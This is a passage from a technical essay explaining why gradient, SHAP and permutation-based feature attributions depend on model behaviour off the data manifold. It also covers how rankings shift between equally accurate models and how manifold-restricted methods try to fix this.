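Conditional Shapley values are 5 and 5 for every model on the line, because they use only the outputs for real people. They avoid the problem by not measuring the effect of changing one input alone.

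### Which directions the data fix

The same argument works for any smooth model. Suppose f and g give the same output everywhere on the data manifold, so their difference h = f − g is zero there. Since h stays at zero as you move along the manifold from a data point, its derivative is zero in every tangent direction. The two models therefore have the same derivative in each of these directions.

Their derivatives in normal directions can differ by any amount. Let q be a smooth function that is zero on the manifold. For any number λ, the model f + λq agrees with f on all possible data, and its gradient is

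∇f(x) + λ∇q(x)

In the income example, q can be t − 0.4m, whose gradient (−0.4, 1) is perpendicular to the line of data. Adding λ times this gradient to the weights (1, 0) gives (1 − 0.4λ, λ), which equals (0, 2.5) when λ = 2.5.

The data determine the derivative for feature i only if that feature's axis is tangent to the data manifold, meaning that some real cases differ slightly in feature i and, to first order, in nothing else. No such cases exist if feature i is an exact smooth function of the other features, as tax is of income.

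On a curved manifold, which partial derivatives the data determine can vary from point to point. Suppose the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, and let q = x² + y² − 1. Adding λq to the model leaves its outputs on the circle unchanged, because q is zero there. At (1, 0), the circle runs in the y direction, so the data determine the derivative with respect to y, but adding λq changes the derivative with respect to x by 2λ. At (0, 1), the data determine the derivative with respect to x but not y. Halfway between these points, where x = y, the data determine neither derivative separately.

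*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a strong version of this for sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a neural network's internal activity as a list of features. If the observed feature values all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension than the whole space, the gradient attribution of an intervention that points partly out of the subspace could be any real number and still fit the observations. So the data may not even fix the sign of a score. As noted in the proof, n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. A study with more genes than patients therefore always leaves some directions undetermined, even if the genes vary freely in the population.

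*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) presents a forecasting model in which one past value plays no part in the predictions on real data, yet plain gradients and integrated gradients both give that value a non-zero score. The score comes from how the model's formula happens to continue outside the support of the data.

More data of the same kind wouldn't determine how a model should behave away from the manifold, so a trained model that behaves strangely there hasn't failed to learn something the data contained. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, consider the best possible image classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. Even this classifier is undefined away from the manifold, because images there have probability zero under every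 class. To discuss its gradient, they first have to spread the data out with noise, which is a further assumption.

Real correlations are rarely exact. If deductions make some people's tax differ from 40% of their income, the support has some width, and in principle the data determine both weights, but only through those deviations. When someone's tax is off by 100 dollars, the predictions of the models (1, 0) and (0, 2.5) differ by only 250 dollars, for incomes of around 50,000 dollars. A little noise in the target or a modest penalty on the weights can easily affect the fitted weights more than a difference that small.

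### What fills the gap in a neural network

In a neural network, the normal part of the gradient often comes from random numbers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show this for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Training starts from random weights wᵢ and adjusts them step by step, while the output weights uᵢ stay fixed. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to wᵢ. If those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, so does every change, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

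The income example shows this with two weights. The same kind of training ends at (0.862, 0.345) if it starts from (0, 0), at (0.517, 1.207) if it starts from (0, 1), and at (1.207, −0.517) if it starts from (0, −1). All three models predict perfectly, but tax gets 48% of the credit in the second and −21% in the third. These shares differ only because the starting weights did, and few people would think to report those.

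The second and third models have perpendicular gradients, but this does not show that they work in entirely different ways. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained groups of image classifiers to rely on different features. They wanted to force the classifiers' gradients to be perpendicular, but saw that classifiers could meet this requirement and still make identical predictions on every natural image. They therefore added a penalty on the part of each gradient normal to the manifold. The penalty typically had no effect on accuracy for ordinary test images, as one would expect if the normal part does not affect predictions there.

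Melamed and colleagues also work out how large the leftover part is. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of normal directions, and k the number of neurons that are active at a given data point. With a standard random start, the length of the normal part of the gradient is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

and at most twice that, each with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and half the directions are normal, the length is between 0.35 and 0.71.

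That is a lot compared with the slopes the network needs for its task. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, point out that typical inputs with d features lie about √d apart. With 10,000 features, they are about 100 apart, so if the outputs for two cases differ by 1, the average slope between them is only about 0.01. They also found that film reviews, fed into a classifier as 32,000 numbers each, varied in only about 6,000 directions, although some of the directions without variation came from padding short reviews. In one negative review, the ten words with the largest gradients were neutral.

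Ordinary training choices change the leftover part of the weights. Starting with smaller random weights shrinks it proportionally. A penalty on squared weights multiplies it at every step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.0001, 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Training longer can therefore change a model's attributions even after its predictions have stopped improving.

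The theorems cover only flat subspaces and this simple type of network, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real images also lie only roughly in a flat subspace. For the MNIST handwritten digits, 153 of the 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, and training can still move the weights a little in the other dimensions. The prediction still held in a deeper network trained on digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When Melamed and colleagues made the initial first-layer weights smaller, altering a classification took larger changes perpendicular to the data, while the size of the change needed within the data subspace stayed almost the same.

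### How much of an attribution lies along the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the tangent part of attributions directly. They projected each attribution E onto the tangent space and compared lengths:

fraction in tangent space = ‖proj E‖ / ‖E‖

The fraction is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one that is perpendicular to it.

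Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues generated images from a manifold they did know. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to represent handwritten digits with ten numbers. Its second half could turn any ten numbers into a new digit. These images had 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels but could vary in only ten ways, and the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the ten numbers gave the tangent directions. A separate network labeled the images. They then trained a classifier on the labeled images, measured its test accuracy at more than 99%, and computed its attributions.

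Even a random direction has a small tangent part, with an expected fraction of about √(10/1024), or 0.1. The averages were:

| Attribution | Fraction in tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.31 |
| Input × Gradient (each derivative times the pixel's value) | 0.40 |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 |

These fractions are ratios of lengths, so they make the tangent part look larger than it is. With a fraction of 0.31, the normal part is three times as long as the tangent part and makes up 90% of the squared length. Even with a fraction of 0.68, the normal part is slightly longer. So for a very accurate classifier, most of the gradient was in directions about which the data provide no information.

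The same ordering held on five other sets of images, including chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, although some of these required estimating the manifold. The gradient was always better aligned than a random direction. Input × Gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, were always better aligned than the plain gradient.

Better classifiers do not automatically have gradients that are better aligned with the data manifold. During training, the fraction of the gradient tangent to the manifold started at the random level and rose quickly, but fell again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no test errors can have a gradient that is entirely tangent for 49% of cases and entirely normal for another 49%.

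They also ran a user study in which participants compared the tangent and normal parts of attributions side by side 600 times. Participants picked the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never picked the normal part. This is little evidence that the tangent part explains the prediction. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random tangent direction also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model.

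### Why robust models have better-aligned gradients

Adversarial training roughly doubled the tangent fraction. The method trains a network on inputs that the program has altered slightly to provoke mistakes, in order to make the network less sensitive to small changes. Srinivas and colleagues explain the connection between robustness and alignment with a short calculation. If you add a small amount of random noise u to an input, the output changes by about ∇f · u. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is

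σ²‖∇f‖²

If you keep only the normal part of the noise, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the normal part of the gradient. Dividing this by the average squared change under the full noise gives the normal share of the squared gradient. For small noise, then, a model is insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

Robust training objectives treat all directions alike, so it is less obvious why they should favour the manifold. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of penalties on the gradient's tangent and normal parts. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it removes the normal part first, because that part can shrink to nothing without any loss of accuracy. The tangent part can't shrink too far, because the output has to change between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

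Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fit this account. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger robust training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, while the on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Only very strong robust training also reduced the on-manifold sensitivity, and accuracy then dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for several methods of robust training, though Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous theory of why it occurs.

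Robust training replaces leftover random numbers with values closer to zero. That makes the attributions less arbitrary, but zero is still a choice. In the income example, the weights with no normal part are (0.862, 0.345), and they still give tax 0.138 of the credit, or nearly all of it if tax is in cents. Projecting an attribution onto the tangent space after training has the same limitation. Choosing zero is easier to defend for images, where every pixel has the same unit. Even there, a gradient along the manifold describes how the output responds to realistic changes in the whole image, not how it would respond if a single pixel changed and its neighbours didn't.

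### Shuffled columns and mixed rows

Gradients concern tiny steps away from the data, but some popular methods involve large ones. Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows of a dataset. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women, so the importance of pregnancy depends partly on what the model predicts for pregnant men.

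Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on a simulated outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch then correlated the first two features at 0.9. The ranking stayed correct for linear models, but in forests and neural networks these two features ranked above the others with a weight of 1, and often above the ninth.

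A smaller experiment shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but correlated with x₁ at 0.9. Near the data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. The corners, where one feature is high and the other is low, contained almost no data. A tree's prediction there is the average outcome of the real cases in the same region of the tree, and in some trees that region was defined partly by x₂. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore changed with both features. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into the corners, which made x₂ look important. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, whose predictions differed from one another far more in the corners than near the data.

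Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the larger simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The importance scores of the two correlated features were again too high for the forest, but this time the scores for the neural network, like those for the linear model, were about the same as they would have been without the correlation. A network's predictions in the empty corners seem to depend on the details of its training.

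Borgonovo and colleagues judge even the network's scores too high, but that depends partly on what the scores are meant to measure. The value they treat as correct for each of the two features falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. They compute it by replacing a feature's value only with values that fit the rest of the row, so it measures what the feature adds to the other nine. If you shuffle the column freely and apply the true formula instead of a trained model, the importance is 0.167 at any correlation. The scores from the linear model and the network were therefore about right as measures of what overwriting an input does, while the forest's were wrong by either measure.

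The errors can be very large when a model's formula allows extreme outputs. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 house-price records. The model explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, the SHAP score of the tax feature was 448. SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the average, which was about 22.5, so the other features' scores must have added up to roughly −460. These scores offset each other, much like the 30 and −20 that the weights (3, −5) produced for income and tax.

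The calculation behind that score included an impossible combination of features for which the model predicted a price of about −1,000. Permutation importance had the same problem. Shuffling a zoning feature raised the squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices, while replacing its values with ones that fitted the rest of the row raised the error by 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, presumably because a forest averages prices from the training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of those prices.

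Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness, since they also mix values from different rows. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe a model that matches the true function on the data distribution and so has no training or test error. Its Shapley values can still differ drastically from those of the true function. Sarpong and Commey extend the warning to common tests of attributions, in which researchers blank out or blur the highest-scoring features and see how much the output changes. The output may change because the altered input is unusual, even if those features were unimportant.

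Hooker and Mentch exempt gradient-based scores from their criticism because these use the model's behaviour close to real cases. That exemption seems too generous. Changing income by one dollar while holding tax fixed already moves the input off the line of data, and the data don't determine the model's output there any more than they do a thousand dollars away.

### Whether the score is still true of the model

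A trained model is still one particular function, with a definite output for someone with an income of 60 and no tax, regardless of why training produced that output. These scores therefore correctly answer the first causal question, about the effect of an input on the prediction.

The answer can also be useful, because impossible inputs do reach models. If a form arrives without a tax figure and the software fills in a zero, the model (0, 2.5) predicts zero for everyone, while the predictions of the model (1, 0) don't change. To anticipate this, an engineer needs to know the effect of the tax input alone, including the part that the data left open. Bordt and colleagues' rule is too strict for an engineer looking for faults. They hold that an attribution without any meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the model is highly sensitive to the features the attribution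 picks out.

The reply works less well for anyone who treats the score as a discovery about income and tax. The model (1, 0) doesn't use tax because of the penalty and the units, and a slightly different training run might have produced a model that does. Someone can also deliberately change how a model behaves away from the data without changing its predictions on real cases, so a reassuring score from an interested party is weak evidence.

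The part of a model that the data leave undetermined is often irrelevant to the effect of a real feature on the prediction. If someone's income rises by 10, their tax rises by 4, and every model on the line raises its prediction by 10. The data determine this effect because the change stays on the manifold. The separate scores for income and tax, which range from 30 and −20 to 0 and 10 across these models, do not help find it.

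The training data also don't determine how a change in tax would affect the real outcome. Suppose the government cuts the tax rate from 40% to 30%. The model (1, 0) will still predict that the target equals income, while the model (0, 2.5) will predict three quarters of income. One of them may be right, depending on whether the target really follows income or tax. We can't tell which from the old records, because tax never changed in them unless income did.

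## How scores change between equally accurate models

When one feature is an exact function of another, as tax was of income, many models can make identical predictions but divide the credit differently. Exact dependence is rare in real data, but a weaker version of the problem remains because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. When features are correlated, such models can easily assign credit differently, because weight can shift from one feature to another with very little loss of accuracy.

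Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give a simple example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, measure the same hidden quantity, which has a standard deviation of 1. Each has a small independent error with standard deviation δ. A third feature, x₃, is unrelated to them. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the candidate models are

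f_α(x) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

with α between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.05, the predictions of the models with α = 0 and α = 1 typically differ by √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07, while the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of more than 2. The marginal Shapley values are (1 + α)x₁, (1 − α)x₂ and x₃. In a case where x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first two features therefore get 1 and 1 from one model, and 2 and 0 from the other. More precise measurements would make the predictions even more alike without bringing these scores any closer. The conditional scores of the first two features stay close to x₁ and x₂ in both models.

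### When similar models must have similar scores

Miroshnikov and colleagues generalise this by treating an attribution method as a map from models to scores. They measure the distance between two models by

‖f − g‖ = √E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ]

where X follows the data distribution. Two models that agree on all the data are at distance zero and count as the same model. An attribution method is stable if the distance between two models' scores is never more than some fixed multiple of the distance between the models.

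Conditional Shapley values pass this test with a multiple of 1. If the root-mean-square difference between two models' predictions is 0.09, the difference between their conditional scores, measured the same way, is at most 0.09, however strong the correlations. This is because conditional values only average predictions for real cases, and averaging can't increase a mean squared difference.

Marginal values are stable only if the distance between models also counts disagreements on the mixed rows used to compute the values. If it counts only disagreements on real cases, two things can go wrong.

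Marginal scores may not be well defined if mixing rows produces, with positive probability, combinations that have probability zero in the data. They are then well defined only if every function that is zero on the data also has marginal scores of zero. For example, say 10% of days have a barometer reading below 1000, 10% have a nearly clear sky, and no day has both. Changing the rain model to add 100 points to the forecast when both occur would change no real forecast. But on every low-pressure day, it would raise the barometer's marginal score by ½ × 0.1 × 100 = 5 points and lower the clouds' score by 5.

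Even if every combination is possible, there may be no limit on how far apart the scores of two similar models can be. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this happens to marginal Shapley values if, for some pair of features i and j, the quantity

[ P(Xᵢ ∈ A) P(Xⱼ ∈ B) / P(Xᵢ ∈ A, Xⱼ ∈ B) ] × [ P(Xᵢ ∈ A) + P(Xⱼ ∈ B) ]

can be made as large as you like by choosing the ranges A and B. The first bracket is how many times more common the combination would be if the features were independent.

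For two jointly Gaussian features, any nonzero correlation is enough. If it is positive, let A be "above average" and B be "extremely low". As B becomes more extreme, the combination becomes increasingly rare compared with how often it would occur under independence, so the first bracket grows without limit while the second stays above ½. A model can give very strange outputs on that combination and lose almost no accuracy.

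This is a worst case over all possible functions, and training produces only a small fraction of them. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that scores might be stable among neural networks and among tree models, but not between the two.

### Two models of the same data, then five

For their first experiment, they generated 25,000 cases in which x₁ and x₂ both closely follow one hidden variable, x₃ is independent, and the outcome is 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. The true formula does not include x₁. They trained two versions of gradient boosting, XGBoost and GBM, on these cases and compared the resulting models. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

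The two models' predictions had a typical size of 1.37 and differed by about 0.09. XGBoost made almost no use of x₁, while GBM used it heavily. Their marginal scores differed by 0.181 for x₁, 0.186 for x₂ and 0.051 for x₃. The differences for x₁ and x₂ are about twice the difference in predictions, whereas the models' conditional scores could not differ by more than their predictions did.

In a second experiment, Miroshnikov and colleagues used XGBoost throughout but varied the noise in x₁ and x₂ between five training sets. They compared each model with the true formula on a common set of cases:

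| Noise level | Error of predictions | Error of x₁'s score | Error of joint score for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.027 |

All five models predict about equally well, but the error in x₁'s score ranges from about the size of the prediction error to ten times as large. Noise in the features reduced the error in this score, presumably because the training data then included cases in which x₁ and x₂ did not vary together.

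As a remedy, Miroshnikov and colleagues propose treating correlated features as one player in the Shapley calculation (last column). If the groups are independent of each other, a group's marginal and conditional scores coincide, so the marginal group scores are stable too. However, a group score does not divide the credit between x₁ and x₂. Conditional scores do, and the division is stable, but it can give half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

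### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, approach the problem through rankings. They give each feature one overall importance per model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and state three requirements for a ranking of features:

- Faithful: if feature j is more important than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
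- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

They also assume that for any two features in the same correlated group, there is a model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. They call this the Rashomon property.

The four-line proof uses two features, j and k, from the same group. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, that order holds for every model. But k is more important in some model, and a faithful ranking would have to put k above j for that model. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

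The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, because no single ranking can match two models that rank a pair of features differently. Correlation enters only through the definition of a group. The property as defined doesn't require the two models to be accurate, although the practical question is when accurate models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues consider features that are exactly interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged. If a model gives two such features different importance, swapping its two inputs produces an equally accurate model that ranks them the other way round. Correlation isn't required here either, since their argument also applies to two independent features with equal effects. Correlation matters because it lets the ranking reverse even for features with unequal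 effects, and makes the gaps between their scores much larger.

The preprint is unclear about how unequal the effects can be. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a flip rate (how often retraining reverses the order) of 48%, and another gives zero. Caraker and colleagues also argue that the Rashomon property is inevitable at any correlation above zero, but they call one step of the argument informal.

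### How often retraining changes the order

Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They mention a 10% threshold for this survey, and in their other experiments they count a pair of features as unstable if its flip rate is above 10%. They consider 68% a lower bound because they estimate the survey's statistical power at only 32%. The 68% is a share of datasets, not of feature pairs, so it doesn't show how much of a typical ranking changes. In their introduction, they describe these as datasets where the "most important feature" changes, which is a stronger claim than saying that some pair is unstable.

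They report that among 50 XGBoost models trained on a well-known breast cancer dataset, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 samples, 162 of the 435 feature pairs (37%) were unstable. But these models used different splits of the data into training and test cases. When the models shared a split and differed only in their random seeds, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable.

The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one is clearly more important to the models than the other. So the claim in the preprint's abstract that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is true only of features with similar importance.

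The difference in importance between correlated features also depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, the feature used for the first split captures most of the signal it shares with correlated features, so later trees use those features less. Caraker and colleagues derive that, for a correlation of ρ, the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a correlated feature. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but the split-count ratios they measured were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A random forest trains its trees independently, so different trees can rely on different features, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

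Lasso often drops one of two nearly identical features, and the ratio is then infinite. The claim that Lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group, making the ratio infinite at any correlation above zero, is too strong. If two features have equal effects and a correlation of 0.5, then with unlimited data Lasso has only one solution, and by symmetry it gives both features the same weight.

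Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, starting from 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The ratio for boosting depends on two of them. One specifies how many splits each feature gets, and the other makes a feature's importance proportional to its number of splits. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies them. In the breast cancer models, the standard deviation of importance per split was 35% of the mean for trees with a single split and 66% for trees of depth six. The argument about random forests is informal.

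### Noise without retraining

A feature ranking can change without retraining because much SHAP software estimates Shapley values by sampling. It fills in missing features from a limited number of background rows, and it may evaluate only some of the possible feature sets. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate this noise from the effect of retraining by using separate random seeds for training and for choosing background rows. In one of their examples, a model rejects a loan applicant with high confidence, yet two SHAP runs for that model and applicant share none of their top three features.

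The experiments used 100 background rows and five seeds, on datasets of between 392 and about 46,000 people. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and rerunning SHAP caused more on the larger ones, though some models were exceptions. Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations. The second seed doesn't fully control which feature sets the software samples, so some of the variation between reruns may not come from the background rows.

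Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on the breast cancer data. They kept one neural network fixed and recomputed its scores 20 times with different background rows. Of the feature pairs, 11% were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. When they trained 20 different networks instead, 87% were unstable. The dataset is small, so this fits the pattern Hwang and colleagues found. Caraker and colleagues also averaged importance over many cases, which cancels much of the sampling noise that would appear in a single applicant's explanation.

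Using more background rows, or averaging over repeated runs, brings the estimate closer to the fixed model's own Shapley values. However, scores that vary less between runs are not necessarily closer to those values. When Hwang and colleagues used cluster centres as the background, the scores varied less but could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data.

### Averaging over models

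Averaging over retrained models estimates a feature's typical importance under a given training procedure, rather than its importance in one model. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. It trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them, which divides the variance by M. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so their averages converge to a tie. DASH reports this tie instead of ranking the features, so it gives up completeness.

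The averages of finitely many models are almost never exactly equal, so an analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if the average difference in importance is less than 1.96 times its standard error. A tie may therefore mean that the features are interchangeable, or just that M is too small to separate them. To get the order right 95% of the time takes about

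M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the expected difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, this is about 120 models.

Caraker and colleagues say that averaging over 25 or more models reduces the flip rate to below 1%, but this pair still had a flip rate of 29.8% with 25 models. They report a rate of zero with 50 models, which may be an artefact because they had trained only 50 and so had no other 50-model average to compare.

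Marginal Shapley values are linear in the model, so the average of several models' scores for one case equals the score for their averaged model. (DASH averages absolute values, for which this isn't exactly true.) Averaged scores therefore describe how inputs affect the predictions of an ensemble, which may not be the model anyone uses.

In one of Caraker and colleagues' examples, a lender has to tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. With one training seed the top reason is income, and with another it is the ratio of debt to income. They recommend using DASH and giving both as joint reasons. But only one model rejected the applicant, and its scores, if computed accurately, describe how it responds to its inputs. DASH's average across models is more useful to the lender, who may want to know whether the model gives income more weight than the debt ratio only because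 of its training seed.

Averaging also removes only the variation that the analyst samples. In the income and tax example, the models trained from starting weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) average to (0.862, 0.345), which still depends on the units. Using more seeds would make the average more precise but would not reveal that dependence.

### What averaging leaves open about causes

None of these averages involves changing a real feature. Caraker and colleagues also derive a bound on how much experimental data is needed to tell two correlated causes apart. In their setup, one feature has an effect of β + δ on the outcome and the other has an effect of β − δ. The experimenter can set only the first feature and wants to know which has the larger effect.

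The bound assumes a soft intervention, which here means that the second feature still follows the first with slope ρ_post after the experimenter sets the first. When the first feature rises by one unit, the outcome then rises by (β + δ) + ρ_post(β − δ). If the effects are the other way round, it rises by (β − δ) + ρ_post(β + δ). These differ by 2δ(1 − ρ_post), so the number of observations must be at least

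n = (z_α + z_η)² σ² / [ 4δ² (1 − ρ_post)² ]

where σ² is now the variance of the noise in the outcome, and z_α and z_η depend on the error rates the experimenter will accept. With β = 1 and δ = 0.1, the two possible slopes are 1.1 and 0.9 if ρ_post = 0, but 1.91 and 1.89 if ρ_post = 0.9. Telling the second pair apart takes 100 times as many observations.

The assumption greatly restricts the bound. If the features are correlated only through a common cause, setting the first doesn't change the second, so ρ_post is zero and the correlation in the original data doesn't matter. A ρ_post of 0.9 means that the first feature influences the second, or that the experimenter's method moves both. If the first feature influences the second, the slope of about 1.9 is already the answer to the third causal question, about the effect of a real feature on the outcome, because that effect includes effects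 through other features. The extra observations are needed only to divide the total into the two features' direct effects.

Averaging scores over models can't replace such an experiment, however many models are included. A barometer reading could rank first in every accurate rain model without causing rain. Disagreement between models is more informative. If equally accurate models give a feature marginal scores with opposite signs for the same case, a good fit to the data is no evidence for either sign of that feature's separate effect.

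## Attributions confined to the data manifold

Equally accurate models can give very different outputs for inputs that never occur, and in some attribution methods these differences affect the scores. To keep such inputs out of the calculation, researchers have built second models that fill in missing feature values realistically, discarded unrealistic mixtures of rows, weighted mixtures by how common they are, removed the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold, and curved the path of integrated gradients to stay near the manifold. Each approach has a drawback, and no method can avoid one when two features are always equal.

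### Learning to complete a partly known case

Conditional Shapley values use only realistic inputs, but a dataset may contain few or no cases that share the known values. Frye and colleagues address this problem by training a second neural network in one of two ways.

The first way uses a generative model called a variational autoencoder, which turns each case into a probability distribution over short codes and can decode any code into a full set of features. Frye and colleagues add another encoder that infers the code from the known features alone, with every missing feature set to −1, a value that never occurs in the data. To estimate v(S), you draw codes from this encoder, decode them into complete cases, run the model being explained on them and average the outputs. You can reuse the generator for every model trained on the same data.

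The second way trains a surrogate, a network g that predicts the model's output from an incomplete case. Training hides a random set of features each time and minimises

(f(x) − g(x_S))²

averaged over cases and sets. The conditional value function makes this average as small as possible, so a well-trained surrogate approximates it. Each new model needs its own surrogate, but the surrogate needed only about a tenth as many evaluations of the model for the same precision.

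Frye and colleagues compared the methods by this squared error on test cases:

| Data | Marginal | Generative | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (age from body measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error can't be zero, because an incomplete case doesn't determine the output. The drug data has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could compute the best achievable error, 0.0436. The surrogate's error was within 0.0005 of that. The table ranks estimators of the conditional value function, so it doesn't count against marginal values, which are meant to measure something else.

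Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, object to both estimators. Generated cases may not keep the known values. For a patient with a blood pressure of 120, for example, the decoder may produce a case with 118. A surrogate that fits its training cases perfectly returns the average output over training rows with exactly the same known values. If every value is unique, all features get the same score, as with the noisy diabetes data.

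The second objection applies to a network that has memorised its training data. Frye and colleagues tuned their surrogates on held-out cases, and a network that had only memorised would be unlikely to reach the test errors in the table. The objection is still a good reason to ask for the test error whenever conditional scores come from a surrogate.

Even perfectly estimated conditional scores can mislead a reader who is looking for causes. Frye and colleagues describe a small dataset in which one feature could be the severity of a disease, another the intensity of treatment, and the outcome death. Sicker patients get more treatment, and at a given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. To put invented numbers on this, suppose half the patients are severely ill, the intensity of treatment matches the severity for 90% of patients, and the model is

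f = 0.10 + 0.40 × severe − 0.05 × intensive

For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, the predicted risk is 0.45. Knowing only the treatment raises the expected prediction from the average of 0.275 to 0.41, because patients who receive it are usually severely ill. If the severity is already known, also knowing the treatment lowers the expected prediction from 0.455 to 0.45. The treatment's conditional score is the average of these two changes, +0.135 and −0.005, which is +0.065, while its marginal score is −0.025.

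Frye and colleagues use their dataset to criticise marginal values. When they average scores over the whole dataset, so that the total reflects the model's accuracy, the treatment's marginal share is negative even though knowing the treatment improves prediction. This is a fair objection to reading marginal scores as shares of accuracy, but a doctor who read +0.065 as a causal effect would withhold a treatment that helps.

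### Discarding unrealistic mixtures

Taufiq and colleagues start from an intervention instead and then restrict it. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

where Z is a region of input space that the analyst considers realistic. If the intervention acts on the numbers fed to the model, you take rows from the data, overwrite the features in S, discard every row that is now outside Z, and average the model's output over the rest. With a classifier ĝ that returns 1 inside Z and 0 outside, the estimate is

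v(S) ≈ E[ f(X) ĝ(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] / E[ ĝ(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

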